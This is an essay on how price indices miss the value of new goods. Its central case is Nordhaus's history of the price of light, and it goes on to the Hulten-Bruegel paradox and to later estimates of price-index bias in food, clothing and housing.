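# Measuring welfare across centuries: Nordhaus's history of lighting and the problem of new goods

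## How price indices turn spending into output, and why new goods escape them

Economic historians usually show how much richer people are than their ancestors with the hockey stick graph, which plots output over centuries or millennia. The line is nearly flat until about 1800 and then rises steeply. Each point on the graph depends on comparing prices between people who bought very different things. In 1996, the economist William Nordhaus used the price of artificial light to show how much that comparison can leave out.

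### From spending to real output

Statisticians mostly observe output as money spent. Spending can grow because people buy more or because prices rise, so statisticians separate the two by dividing spending by a price index, a number that tracks the cost of a set of goods over time. If a country's spending rises from $100 million to $300 million while its price index doubles, its real output has risen by half, to $150 million in first-year prices. Dividing money wages by the index gives real wages in the same way. Any error in the index makes these results wrong too. If prices in the example had actually stayed level, real output would have tripled.

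Bresnahan and Gordon (1996), in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*, give the standard definition of an ideal cost-of-living index, which is the ratio of the least spending needed to reach the same level of well-being in two situations. If e(p, u) is the least spending that gets a household to well-being u at prices p, the index between period 0 and period 1 is e(p₁, u) / e(p₀, u). If beef becomes expensive and the household can be just as content with chicken, the ideal index allows for the switch.

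Nobody observes u, so statistical agencies price a basket of goods instead. Armknecht, Lane and Stewart (1996), who worked at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, explain in *New Products and the U.S. Consumer Price Index* that the bureau regards its consumer price index as an approximation to a cost-of-living index, but computes the changing cost of the things people bought in a base period. Diewert, Greenlees and Hulten (2009), in their *Introduction* to a volume on price measurement, note that few agencies worldwide have adopted the cost of living as their goal. The rival view is that an index should follow the price of a fixed basket. A fixed basket leaves out new goods, meaning products that did not exist in the earlier of the two periods being compared.

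### A candle and a lamp

Suppose people light their homes with $1 candles that each give 10 units of light. Then a $2 lamp that gives 100 units comes on the market. The price of a unit of light falls 80 percent, from 10 cents to 2 cents.

A statistician who wants to add the lamp to the index will normally link it in. In one month the agency collects both prices, the candle's for the last time and the lamp's for the first. The index follows the candle up to that month and the lamp from then on. Because both prices come from the same month, the statistician treats the whole $1 gap between them as a difference in quality, as if the lamp were worth exactly two candles, so the switch doesn't change the index. If the lamp's price later drops to $1.80, the lighting index will fall by 10 percent, but it will never include the drop in the price of light from 10 cents to 2 cents.

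The loss carries over to output. A household that spends $10 a month on light got 100 units before the lamp and gets 500 after it. Because neither its spending nor the index has changed, its measured real consumption of light stays the same.

Linking would have given the right answer if the lamp had produced 20 units, because a $2 lamp would then have been worth two candles. The method fails to the extent that the new good is a better bargain than the old one, which is presumably why people buy it. Comparing the two prices directly, as if the lamp and the candle were the same good, would be worse, because the price would appear to double. The bureau uses direct comparison only for replacements of similar quality. Armknecht and colleagues concede that even then, when televisions get cheaper and better at once, the index captures the fall in price but can miss the gain in quality. They also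 suggest that an index might price light itself, since consumers value light rather than bulbs or electricity, though the bureau had never tried this.

### Goods that arrive late

In the candle example, the lamp enters the index as soon as it is on sale, but some real products were added years after they went on sale. Bresnahan and Gordon report that cars entered the US index only in 1935. In the same volume, Daniel Raff and Manuel Trajtenberg estimate that car prices, adjusted for quality and general inflation, fell by roughly 5 percent a year between 1906 and 1940, and fell fastest in the first decade.

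Video recorders are the better-documented case. Americans bought about 400,000 of them in 1978, at around $1,240 each, and 11.7 million in 1987, at around $486. The bureau had no category for them until it revised the whole index in 1987. By then, according to Armknecht and colleagues, the price had fallen by some 60 percent and the machines had improved considerably, but neither change had affected the index. Mobile phones took longer to enter the index. They went on sale in 1983 and were added in 1998, when more than 55 million were in use. Hausman, in *New Products and Price Indices*, observes that adding them had no effect on the index because their price had not changed since the month before. He calculates that the official index for telecommunications services rose by about 1.1 percent a year from 1988 to 1997, when it should have fallen by about 0.8 percent a year.

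The effect on the index as a whole is less clear. A US National Research Council panel, in *New Goods and New Outlets* (2002), put the effect of the video recorder at well under a tenth of 1 percent of the overall index. It also pointed out that some firms launch a product cheaply to win customers, so late entry need not always bias the index upwards. But where prices do fall early, an index that adds the product late misses much of the decline. The panel cited a study of semiconductors by Ellen Dulberger in which the price index fell by 29.2 percent a year if new chips entered after one year, by 20.1 percent if they entered after three, and hardly at all if they entered after five.

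### Pricing a good before it exists

Even if a new product entered the index promptly, the index would still leave out whatever buyers gained on the day it appeared. In 1940 the economist John Hicks proposed fixing this by giving the good a price for the period before it existed. This reservation price is the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the good. Its arrival then counts as a price fall from the reservation price to the price in the shops.

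How much a new lamp lowers the cost of living depends on what people would have been willing to pay for it. Suppose the lamp sells for $2, and one buyer would have paid $10, another $6 and a third $2. The first buyer gains $8 and the second $4, for a total consumer surplus of $12. The reservation price, at which nobody would buy the lamp, is just above $10. To calculate a cost-of-living index, economists estimate the income people would need without the lamp to be as well off as they are with it, then divide that by their actual income.

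The best-known attempt to do this with data is Hausman (1996), *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, which studied Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a breakfast cereal that General Mills introduced in 1989 alongside two established kinds of Cheerios. Hausman chose it because it was so similar to existing products that one might expect it to add almost no value. Using weekly sales in different cities, he estimated how demand for each brand responded to its own price and its rivals' prices, then extended the new cereal's demand curve to the reservation price, at which sales would reach zero. He estimated this price at $7.14, about twice the average price of $3.48, and the surplus at about $78 million a year, or 31 cents per American.

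Hausman then extended his estimate to cereals in general. Brands less than ten years old made up about a quarter of cereal sales. If each had arrived at half its reservation price, the price index for cereal would be about 25 percent too high. But a firm with a new brand can raise the prices of its old ones, because some of the customers who leave them will switch to the new brand. When Hausman allowed for this, his estimate fell to about 20 percent. The 25 percent estimate is much weaker than the $7.14 one because it treats one cereal as typical of all the others, on assumptions that Hausman himself calls "perhaps unrealistic".

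Nobody in the data paid anything close to $7.14, so the figure depends on the shape of the demand curve at prices where there are no observations. Hausman responded by drawing a straight line from the observed price, which gives a lower bound of $5.55 to $5.94 for any demand curve of the usual convex shape. In a comment printed with Hausman's chapter, Bresnahan disputed the estimated slope of the curve. Hausman had assumed that shifts in demand are local, so that when a brand's price moves in many cities together, the cause must be a change in cost. A national advertising campaign violates this assumption because it raises sales and prices everywhere at once. Buyers then appear less sensitive to price than they are, and the estimated surplus is too large. The objection also applies to the lower bound, which uses the same estimated slope.

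Bresnahan and Gordon, who edited the volume, had a more basic doubt. They note that a new food can only take up stomach space that an older one used to fill, and that marketing may account for some of the apparent gain. In their example, if statisticians credit consumers with a surplus when low hemlines come in, they must credit them with another when high ones return, so welfare will seem to rise forever as fashion alternates between the two.

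Statistical agencies have mostly avoided reservation prices. The National Research Council panel concluded that the consumer price index should not include them, partly because the estimates are fragile and partly because some members thought it a misuse of language to say that the mobile phone had lowered the price level. Diewert and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with the panel's qualified support for quality adjustment, since e-mail brings the same kind of gain as a slightly better television. The matter was still open in 2022, when Diewert and Feenstra (2022), in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*, listed new goods among the more pressing problems agencies face.

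A newer approach asks people directly how much they value a good, without using a demand curve. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that adds the benefits of new and free goods to gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output. They run choice experiments to find out what people would accept to give up a product for a time, designed so that participants have a reason to answer truthfully. In a 2023 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that Facebook added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth and that better smartphones added about 0.63. The method works for goods that people now have and could give up, so it cannot measure what someone in 1800 would have paid for a light bulb.

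### The Sears catalogue, forwards and backwards

Even for goods that everybody can price, it is unclear whose valuation should count. Bresnahan and Gordon retell an old thought experiment among economists, in which you have $1,000 to spend from either the 1893 or the 1993 Sears, Roebuck catalogue. They suggest that most people would want to split the money, spending the first few hundred dollars at 1893 prices, on work trousers at $2.29 or (going beyond the catalogue) steak at 50 cents a pound, and the last few hundred on video recorders and compact-disc players. The official indices strongly favour 1893, since they imply that a dollar in 1993 bought less than a tenth of what it bought a century earlier. Bresnahan and Gordon guess that, if asked how much more income one needed in 1993 to live equally well, people would say three, five or seven times as much, rather than more than ten.

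Price indices contain the same ambiguity, because a statistician has to weight each price change by somebody's spending. Suppose a household spends $90 of its $100 on food and $10 on light. The price of food then doubles, and the price of light falls to a fifth of its earlier level. An index weighted by the household's original spending is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.82, a rise of 82 percent. Suppose the household now spends $80 on food and $20 on light. At the old prices, these purchases would have cost $40 and $100, or $140 in all, so an index weighted by the new spending is 100/140, or 0.71, a fall of 29 percent.

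Both calculations are correct. Economists call the early-weighted index a Laspeyres index and the late-weighted one a Paasche index. If tastes don't change, the Laspeyres index overstates the rise in the cost of living, because it ignores people's switch to goods that have become cheaper, and the Paasche index understates it. Statisticians often take the geometric mean of the two, here 1.14. This is reasonable over a year or two, when the two numbers are close. Over a century, tastes also change, partly because of the new goods. A suburban family today would be badly off without a car, but its great-grandparents lived within walking distance of the shops and met their neighbours on the way. The editors argue that valuing the car by the suburban family's needs overstates what it added.

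### When a single index exists

Much of this trouble goes away if everyone has the same unchanging tastes and those preferences are homothetic. Preferences are homothetic when rich and poor divide their spending among goods in the same proportions, so that a household whose income doubles buys twice as much of everything. The least spending that reaches well-being u can then be written as u × a(p), where a(p) depends on prices alone. The u cancels in the cost-of-living ratio, leaving a(p₁) / a(p₀), which is the same for rich and poor. Early-weighted and late-weighted indices would still differ, but the one true number would lie between them.

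Real people do not have homothetic preferences. Poor households spend a larger share of their budgets on food than rich ones do, and the Sears shopper wants to spend the first $200 at 1893 prices and the last $200 at 1993 prices. So the cost-of-living ratio depends on which standard of living one picks.

Growth statistics string many short comparisons together, so measured output can depend on an economy's past as well as on what it produces now. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines an economy that produces only food, in quantities that grow by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartets grows by 1 percent a year. As food becomes more plentiful, people shift their spending to music, and measured growth falls from 5 percent towards 1, even though they have as much food as they would have had anyway, plus the music.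 If the quartets later disappear, measured output falls, and the economy ends up with the same amount of food it would have had without them but a lower real GDP.

### Across borders

Comparisons between countries have the same difficulty. Purchasing power parity (PPP) is the conversion rate between two currencies at which the same goods cost the same. In an example from the magazine Asterisk, if a fast-food item costs $5 in the United States and 20 yuan in China, the parity for that item is 4 yuan to the dollar. Statisticians calculate parities for whole baskets of goods and express the results in international dollars, a unit tied to what a US dollar bought in a stated year.

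GDP comparisons based on purchasing power parities are less solid than they look. Deaton and Heston (2010), in *Understanding PPPs and PPP-based National Accounts*, record that the World Bank's figure for China's GDP per person in 2005 fell from $6,757 to $4,088 in international dollars after a new round of price collection. India's fell from $3,452 to $2,222. Better data can correct such errors, but parts of the exercise are, in their words, "close to being impossible in theory". A farm labourer in Thailand lives on rice and one in Ethiopia lives on teff, a local grain. Rice is hard to find in Ethiopia and nobody sells teff in Thailand, so there is no common price to start from. Deaton and Heston reject the option of assuming that both labourers have the same homothetic tastes and working out what each would have bought, because more than 150 years of research on household budgets contradicts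 that assumption. They prefer to treat the parities as statistical averages of prices, and admit that this leaves the parities' meaning for welfare unclear.

Deaton and Heston add that comparisons over long stretches of history grow less reliable the further back they go, for essentially the same reason. Asterisk quotes an estimate that output per person in Roman Italy in the year 1 was $1,407 in 2011 international dollars. Taken literally, this means the average Roman produced enough to buy $1,407 worth of everyday goods in the United States in 2011, most of which had not been invented in the year 1.

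## How Nordhaus priced light from open fires to fluorescent bulbs

Nordhaus compared candles with lamps by pricing the light they provide. Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality*, called illumination "invariant", meaning that the service stays the same while the devices that provide it change. Few goods can be priced this easily. A horse and a car both provide transport, but as Bresnahan and Gordon point out, they differ in speed, comfort, dirt and flexibility, so there is no single quantity to price.

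The lumen measures how much visible light a source gives off. A wax candle gives about 13 lumens and a 60-watt filament bulb about 700. The natural unit for pricing light is the lumen-hour, the light that a one-lumen source gives in an hour. An economist can track the price of a lumen-hour without linking the prices of successive devices, so the index includes what households save by switching from candles to lamps.

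### From fuel to hours of work

Nordhaus first needed the efficiency of each device, meaning how much light it gives for the energy it uses. He expressed this in lumen-hours per 1,000 British thermal units (Btu), where one Btu is roughly the heat that warms a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. He used the efficiency to calculate how much fuel a fixed quantity of light required, then multiplied that by the price of the fuel to get what he called the true price of light. He divided the true price by the hourly wage to find how long people had to work to pay for the light.

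Suppose, in round numbers that resemble Nordhaus's results, that candle fat in 1800 cost 1 cent per 1,000 Btu and workers earned 9 cents an hour. A tallow (animal fat) candle gave about 22 lumen-hours per 1,000 Btu, so a worker had to burn about 45,000 Btu of tallow to get 1,000 lumen-hours. That cost 45 cents, or five hours' pay. Suppose that by 1992 energy cost 3 cents per 1,000 Btu and the wage was $13.50 an hour. A compact fluorescent, an energy-saving bulb that fits an ordinary socket, gave 20,011 lumen-hours per 1,000 Btu. It needed 50 Btu to produce the same light, which cost 0.15 cents, or less than half a second's pay.

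Counting the hours of work needed to get light also works for people who gathered their own fuel, because it doesn't require money.

### A wood fire and a Roman lamp

Nordhaus extended the series back to prehistory and antiquity by running tests at home. As Tim Harford recounts in the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, Nordhaus burned 20 pounds of wood, which lasted about three hours, and recorded the firelight with a Minolta light meter. He also bought a Roman terracotta lamp, fitted it with a wick and filled it with sesame oil. According to Asterisk, 60 millilitres of oil burned for 17 hours and gave 17.5 lumen-hours per 1,000 Btu. Bresnahan and Gordon report that the compact fluorescent was 30,000 times as efficient as an open fire, which puts the fire at about 0.7 lumen-hours per 1,000 Btu.

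The table gives Nordhaus's main figures. The hours for the 1990 bulb come from the BBC's comparison of how long a week's wages would have kept a bulb lit in 1990 and 1992.

| Source of light | Lumen-hours per 1,000 Btu | Hours of work per 1,000 lumen-hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open wood fire | about 0.7 | about 58 |
| Roman lamp, sesame oil | 17.5 | – |
| Tallow candle, 1800 | 22 | 5.4 |
| Lighting around 1890 | – | 0.133 |
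| Filament bulb, 1990 | about 4,150 | about 0.0006 |
| Compact fluorescent, 1992 | 20,011 | 0.00012 |

The candle of 1800 was only about 25 percent more efficient than the Roman lamp. Over the next 192 years, efficiency rose about 900-fold. According to Nordhaus's figures, quoted in HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now*, an early gas lamp was about three times as efficient as the tallow candle, the filament bulb of 1883 about 35 times, and the filament bulb of 1990 about 190 times.

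At 5.4 hours of work per 1,000 lumen-hours, someone in 1800 who spent one 60-hour working week a year earning money for candles could buy about 11,000 lumen-hours, enough to burn a single candle for 2 hours and 20 minutes each evening. The same 60 hours of work in 1992 would have kept a modern bulb lit day and night for 52 years. In rougher figures he gave the radio reporters Kestenbaum and Goldstein, Nordhaus estimated that a day's work bought perhaps 10 minutes of light for a room in ancient Babylon, about five hours with a kerosene lamp, and about 20,000 hours in the 1990s.

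The earliest figures are the weakest because they depend on one fire, one lamp and a guess about how long people took to gather wood. A fire also heats, cooks and keeps animals away, so counting all the wood as fuel for lighting overstates the price of prehistoric light. These doubts apply to the BBC's statement that the price of light has fallen by a factor of 500,000, because that figure compares hours of work in 1992 with hours spent gathering firewood. They don't affect Nordhaus's main result, which starts with the candle of 1800.

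### Where the factor of 900 to 1,600 comes from

For his main result, Nordhaus compared the true price of light with a conventional price, which he built from the prices of the things people bought to make light, as a statistical agency would. According to The Economist's *The trouble with GDP* (2016), the conventional price rose three- to fivefold from 1800 to 1992. Over the same period, the true price in money of the day fell to about one three-hundredth of its 1800 level.

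If the conventional index triples while the true price falls to 1/300 of its starting level, the two end up a factor of 3 × 300 = 900 apart. If the index rises fivefold, the factor is 1,500. Nordhaus's published range is 900 to 1,600, and rounding in the reported figures probably explains the gap between 1,500 and 1,600. The conventional index understates growth in output by the same factor. If spending on light had risen 15-fold, an economist using the tripled index would conclude that people consumed five times as much light as before, when they actually consumed 4,500 times as much.

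Bresnahan and Gordon put the gap at 3.6 percent a year, relative to an index of energy prices. Compounded over 192 years, this is a factor of about 890 (1.036¹⁹²). A factor of 1,600 would require about 3.9 percent a year. An error of this size in the price of one small item would be easy to overlook in any single year.

The lower figure is also very close to the gain in efficiency from the tallow candle to the compact fluorescent, 20,011/22, or about 910. This is roughly to be expected, because the true price of light is the price of energy divided by the efficiency of the lamp. An index that follows energy prices will therefore diverge from the true price as fast as lamps become more efficient.

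This gap is smaller than the 45,000-fold fall in the hours of work needed to buy a given amount of light, from 5.4 to 0.00012. Most of the difference comes from wages. If the money price of light fell 300-fold and the hours needed to buy it fell 45,000-fold, money wages must have risen about 150-fold. Energy prices rose about threefold, so an hour's work would have bought about 50 times as much candlelight even if nobody had ever improved on the candle. A conventional index already captures that factor of 50 but misses the other factor of about 900.

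The result also depends heavily on which lamp represents 1992. The compact fluorescent was nearly five times as efficient as the filament bulb of 1990, but most households were slow to switch. In *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, Fouquet and Pearson (2012) wrote that compact fluorescents had only begun to affect average lighting prices in Britain, because people had been slower than expected to buy them. If the comparison ends with the filament bulb, the factor falls to roughly 190 to 330. In *Consumer Surplus from Energy Transitions*, Fouquet (2017) summarises Nordhaus's own findings as a range of 25 to 750, depending on the method. The factor is therefore less certain than the published range suggests, although even 25 would be a very large error for a price index.

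### British prices, and lighting since 1992

Fouquet and Pearson built a similar series for Britain. They took candle prices from the records of institutions such as Eton College, Greenwich Hospital and the Navy, and later prices from gas companies and government statistics. They averaged across all the kinds of lighting in use, weighted by what people spent on each, so their result doesn't depend on choosing one lamp to represent each date. They also adjusted for inflation with a consumer price index. In pounds of the year 2000, a million lumen-hours cost about £8,000 in 1800, £250 in 1900 and £2.50 in 2000, a fall of more than 3,000-fold.

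Fouquet and Pearson's series is consistent with Nordhaus's 300-fold fall, which is not adjusted for inflation. American money wages rose about 150-fold over his period, but only about 13-fold after adjusting for inflation with official figures, so official consumer prices must have risen 11- or 12-fold. Adjusted for that inflation, Nordhaus's fall is roughly 3,500-fold. The agreement is encouraging, but Fouquet and Pearson took many of their lamp efficiencies from Nordhaus, so any mistake in those would affect both series. Their fuel prices provide the independent check.

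Fouquet and Pearson estimate that Britain's total consumption of light was about 40,000 times greater in 2000 than in 1800. In 1800, the average person used about 1,100 lumen-hours a year, which a 100-watt filament bulb gives in about 40 minutes. By 2000, counting all the lighting in the country, the figure was 13 million, equivalent to burning the same bulb for about 22 hours a day. These quantities are less certain than the prices. Fouquet and Pearson had to extrapolate early gas use from London to the rest of the country, and their earlier paper, *Seven centuries of energy services* (2006), estimated a 25,000-fold rise in total consumption. Both papers found about the same fall in price.

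Since Nordhaus's study, light-emitting diodes (LEDs) have replaced most other bulbs. Fouquet's 2017 figure for LED lighting is 66 lumens per watt, slightly below the 68 of the 1992 compact fluorescent, at a cost of less than £1 per million lumen-hours in 2000 prices. The U.S. Department of Energy (2015) reported that one manufacturer's warm-white LEDs improved from about 40 lumens per watt in 2008 to more than 120 in 2014, while their price per 1,000 lumens fell from about $15 to $2.50. These figures are for components, and a complete lamp loses some of the light. Even without that loss, 120 lumens per watt is less than twice the efficiency of the 1992 bulb. At the average rate of improvement since 1800, efficiency would have slightly more than doubled between 1992 and 2014, so LEDs came close to matching the trend.

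The average price of light in Britain has fallen less than the best LEDs would suggest. Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, which uses newer data from Fouquet, puts it at £2.15 per million lumen-hours in 2023, in 2000 prices. This is about 1/16,000 of the price in the 1300s but only slightly below Fouquet and Pearson's £2.50 for 2000. Older lamps that stayed in use and more expensive electricity probably both limited the fall after 2000.

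### What a lumen-hour leaves out

A lumen-hour measures only the quantity of light, and some of what it omits would make the improvement since 1800 look larger. Tallow candles smoked and stank. Kerosene lamps dripped, smelled and sometimes started fires. Fouquet and Pearson note that gas lighting reduced the risk of fire and so the cost of insurance. People also spent time trimming wicks and cleaning lamps, and Bresnahan and Gordon think a proper cost-of-living index should count that time. Electric bulbs avoid nearly all of these problems, so a price that included the nuisance and danger would have fallen even further.

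The calculation also errs in the opposite direction, because it divides the price of energy by the lamp's efficiency and ignores what people paid for the lamp, pipes or wiring. Fouquet and Pearson looked for lamp prices but couldn't find enough to use. A candle needs almost no equipment, so the omission makes modern lighting look cheaper than it was. Gas was cheap per lumen-hour for much of the nineteenth century, but the cost of installing pipes kept many poor households from using it until companies introduced coin-operated meters in the 1890s.

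Differences in colour could bias the result in either direction. Benjamin Franklin was pleased with the strong white light of candles made from sperm whale oil, and a buyer who shared his taste gained something that lumens don't measure. But many people kept buying filament bulbs when compact fluorescents would have given them the same number of lumens for a fifth of the electricity. They may have disliked the colour of fluorescent light, in which case the switch to fluorescents was worth less than the fall in price implies. The higher price of fluorescent bulbs could also explain their choice.

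The largest omission from the price of a lumen-hour is probably the value of what people did with the light. Bresnahan and Gordon argue that cheap lighting effectively added time to the day, because people could read, work and see friends on winter evenings that they had previously spent in the dark. The price therefore understates what the first good lamps were worth. But extra light is worth less and less to people who already have plenty, and Bresnahan and Gordon suggest that our great-grandparents would find most modern uses of light extremely wasteful.

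Fouquet tried to value both effects by estimating the consumer surplus from lighting in Britain. He inferred the value of the first few lumen-hours from the prices people paid when they could afford only a little light, and adjusted those prices for later growth in income. On his estimates, the surplus rose from about 1 percent of GDP in 1800, when people used candles, to 10 percent in 1900 with gas and 13 percent in 1950 with electricity. It then shrank as a share of GDP between 1950 and 2000, even though the average Briton's use of light roughly quadrupled and average income tripled. The method assumes that people's underlying tastes stayed the same over two centuries, which is doubtful, but it gives some idea of how far the benefits of light can lag behind the quantity.

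## Whether the result for light extends to the whole economy

Light takes up so little of people's spending that even a huge error in its price has only a small effect on total real income. According to Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014), Jeff Tsao and colleagues at Sandia, a US national laboratory, estimated that the world has spent about 0.72 percent of its GDP on light for the past 300 years. Scientific American's *Lower Cost Lighting May Not Lower Cost* explains that the share has stayed level because people use more light when it gets cheaper.

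If a household always spends a share s of its budget on light, a 1 percent fall in the price of light lowers its cost of living by s times 1 percent. Cutting the price by a factor of F therefore multiplies the household's real income by F^s. For small gains, the proportional increase is about s times the natural logarithm of F. Conventional indices understate the fall in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600, whose logarithm is 6.8 to 7.4. With s equal to 0.0072, the increase is about 0.05, so correcting the price of light raises real income in 1992, relative to 1800, by about 5 percent.

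The missed gain is larger if households spent a larger share of their income on light. econlife (2018), summarising Nordhaus, reports that a typical urban middle-class household spent about 4 percent of its income on candles, oil, lamps and matches in 1800, and less than 1 percent in the 1990s. The missed gain is a little over 30 percent if the share stayed at 4 percent, and smaller if it shrank. Either gain is small compared with the official estimate of a 13-fold rise in American real wages between 1800 and 1992.

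Light therefore matters mostly as an example. If price indices are comparably wrong for many other goods, the total error could be very large. Equitable Growth takes this view, arguing that progress in lighting was not very special. The evidence from other uses of energy is mixed. Fouquet found that the consumer surplus from transport grew dramatically, as it did for lighting, but that the gains from better heating were modest.

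### Nordhaus's low and high estimates

Nordhaus tried to estimate the error for the whole economy by sorting goods and services into three groups, according to how much technology had changed them. Food eaten at home, for example, had changed little, while transport, home entertainment and medical care had changed enormously. He then assumed a price-index bias for each group, which is the yearly gap between measured inflation and the true rise in the cost of living.

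Nordhaus made a low and a high set of assumptions. Gordon, in *Apparel Prices 1914-1993 and the Hulten/Bruegel Paradox*, gives the resulting bias as 0.5 percent a year in the low case and 1.4 percent in the high. Both are far below the 3.6 percent a year for light, but they apply to everything people buy. Correcting for the bias, real wages rose 40-fold between 1800 and 1992 in the low case and 190-fold in the high.

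Most of the difference comes from compounding. A bias of 1.4 percent a year compounds to a factor of about 14 over 192 years, and multiplying the official figure of 13 by that factor gives roughly 190. For the low estimate, the factor is only about 3.

These estimates have a much weaker basis than the price of light. Nordhaus had measurements of lamps and records of fuel prices, but no comparable series for medicine or entertainment, so he had to guess the rates. Bresnahan and Gordon describe this part of the study as "more speculative territory".

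### Hulten's objection

The economist Charles Hulten, who commented on the study when it first appeared, worked out what the estimates imply about living standards in 1800. Disposable income per person in the United States was about $17,200 in 1991. Dividing that figure by each growth factor gives the implied income per person in 1800, in 1991 dollars.

| Estimate | Growth in real wages, 1800–1992 | Implied income per person in 1800 |
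| --- | --- | --- |
| Official | 13-fold | $1,300 |
| Low bias | 40-fold | $430 |
| High bias | 190-fold | $90 |

Nobody could have lived on $90 a year. Gordon makes the same point with a slightly different calculation. If the high bias is right, the median household of 1800 had $143 a year in 1992 prices, or 39 cents a day. That would have bought 1.3 pounds of potatoes for the whole household, with nothing left for clothing or shelter.

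Gordon then extends the high bias back to 1569, the year the painter Pieter Bruegel the Elder died. Even if official statistics showed no growth between 1569 and 1800, real wages would have risen 5,482-fold from 1569 to 1992. The median household of 1569 would have had $5.59 a year, enough for 0.8 ounces of potatoes a day. Gordon calls this the Hulten-Bruegel paradox, because the people in Bruegel's paintings look well fed, well dressed and solidly housed. A painter's choice of subject is poor evidence about average incomes, but the argument hardly depends on the paintings, since people in 1569 ate enough to stay alive and raise children, which nobody can do on 0.8 ounces of potatoes a day.

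I̶n̶ f̶a̶c̶t̶,̶ the low estimate is harder to rule out.

At the potato price in Gordon's example, $430 a year would buy each person nearly four pounds of potatoes a day. That is still too little food for a working adult, but the same money would have bought more calories as flour.

The objection is to backcasting, which produces absurd results by assuming that a later rate of bias also held in earlier centuries. A bias of 1.4 percent a year is quite plausible for the late twentieth century. The Boskin Commission, a panel of economists that reported to the US Senate in 1996, estimated it at between 0.8 and 1.6 percent.

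### Measuring the bias from what people ate

Costa (2001), in *Estimating Real Income in the United States from 1888 to 1994*, tested whether the bias had been constant. She used a method devised by the economist Bruce Hamilton, which relies on Engel's law, the observation that households spend a smaller share of their budgets on food as they get richer. Suppose one family in 1919 and another in 1935 have the same number of children and the same spending after adjustment for official inflation. If the 1935 family spends a smaller share on food, and changes in the relative price of food don't explain it, that family is probably richer than the official figures imply, which would mean that the index overstated inflation.

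For example, Costa found that families with the same measured real spending devoted 1.6 percentage points less of it to food at home in 1935 than in 1919. She also compared richer and poorer families and found that this share falls by about 0.128 points for each 1 percent rise in spending. The families of 1935 were therefore about 13 percent better off than the price index implied, which means the index had overstated the cost of living by about 12 percent, or 0.7 percent a year.

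She repeated the exercise with household surveys from other years, and checked the results against spending on recreation, whose share rises with income.

| Period | Best estimate of bias, percent a year | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1888–1919 | −0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| 1919–1935 | 0.7 | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| 1960–1972 | 0.4 | −0.2 to 0.4 |
| 1972–1982 | 2.7 | 1.9 to 3.9 |
| 1982–1994 | 0.6 | 0.1 to 1.6 |

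There is no estimate for 1935 to 1960, because the relationship between food and total spending changed too much between the pre-war and post-war surveys.

A bias that varies this much would resolve much of the paradox. If the bias were zero before 1919 and 1.4 percent a year afterwards, real wages would have risen about 36-fold from 1800 to 1992. Income per person in 1800 would have been about $480, close to the low estimate.

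The highest rate in the table also has little to do with new goods. In the 1970s, the index effectively counted house prices twice, directly and through mortgage payments, and it left out the tax relief on mortgages. Costa cites an estimate that errors in housing costs alone added about 2 percent a year to the bias between 1972 and 1980. Those errors don't measure technological progress, so it would make no sense to project them back to 1800.

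Costa's method can't detect improvements in the quality of goods, which seriously limits its use for judging Nordhaus's argument. A family that buys a better lamp for the same money may go on spending the same share of its budget on food. Nordhaus estimates that the price of light fell fastest between 1860 and 1950, a period that includes the years 1888 to 1919, for which Costa found almost no bias. Her result is therefore compatible with large gains from electric light that neither the index nor the food share recorded.

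The method also attributes any unexplained change in food spending to bias in the price index. Logan (2008), in *Are Engel Curve Estimates of CPI Bias Biased?*, showed that the effect of household size on food spending changed considerably between 1888 and 1935. When he allowed for this, his estimates of the bias fell by at least a quarter, and usually by more than half. This makes a large and constant bias before 1935 even less likely, at least for the kinds of error the method can detect.

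### Dresses in the Sears catalogue

The bias can also be negative, so that an index understates inflation. Gordon looked for cases among the necessities that made up most of a poor household's budget, starting with clothing. Between 1914 and 1993, the price of the median dress in the Sears catalogue rose 32.7-fold, while the official index for clothing rose only 7.6-fold.

Gordon found little sign that better dresses explained the gap. Dresses in the earlier catalogues had more silk and decoration, and he judged their quality to be, if anything, higher. He attributed the gap to shops raising prices when they changed styles. An index that compares only identical items misses those increases because the old styles are no longer on sale.

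To test this, he built two indices from the same catalogues. One followed only identical dresses from year to year. The other was a hedonic index, which uses statistics to estimate what buyers pay for features such as fabric, weight and lace, and measures how prices change when those features stay the same. Between 1978 and 1979, the index of identical dresses rose by 4.5 percent and the hedonic index by 27.2 percent. The index of identical dresses relied on a single dress sold in two ranges of sizes, while the hedonic index used 116 observations.

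This is the candle-and-lamp problem in reverse, because linking one year's dress to the next hid a rise in price instead of a fall.

Gordon concluded that the official index had understated clothing inflation by 1.5 to 2 percent a year from 1947 to 1988. His figure for dresses was higher, at 2.8 percent, but he lowered it for clothing as a whole because Sears had moved from the bottom of the market towards the middle, and because styles change less often in men's and children's clothes. Extending the result from one retailer's dresses to all clothing is still a large step.

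Even so, the effect on total real income is modest. At those rates, the index would have missed roughly a doubling of clothing prices. If clothing took a tenth of spending, the missed increase would add about 7 percent to the overall cost of living. Housing has a much larger weight, and Gordon (2010), in *Price Index Bias in the 20th Century for the United States*, reported a similar problem there. A study of rents in Evanston, Illinois, suggested that the index had understated rent growth by about 1.4 percent a year.

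These findings weaken the case for a high average bias in the twentieth century, but we can infer little from them about 1800 or 1569. Gordon found no downward bias in clothing before 1947, and the paradox disappears if the bias was close to zero in earlier centuries. In a 2010 survey, Gordon found "a near-total dearth of evidence" on the bias from new products.

### One price index for rich and poor

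Better price data would not remove the paradox entirely, because rich and poor people buy different things. Suppose the official index was accurate for food from 1800 to 1992 but overstated the price of everything else by a factor of 100. For a labourer who spent 80 percent of his budget on food, the correction is 100^0.2, or about 2.5. For a modern household that spends 15 percent on food, it is 100^0.85, or about 50. Applying the modern household's correction to the labourer would make him look 20 times poorer than he was.

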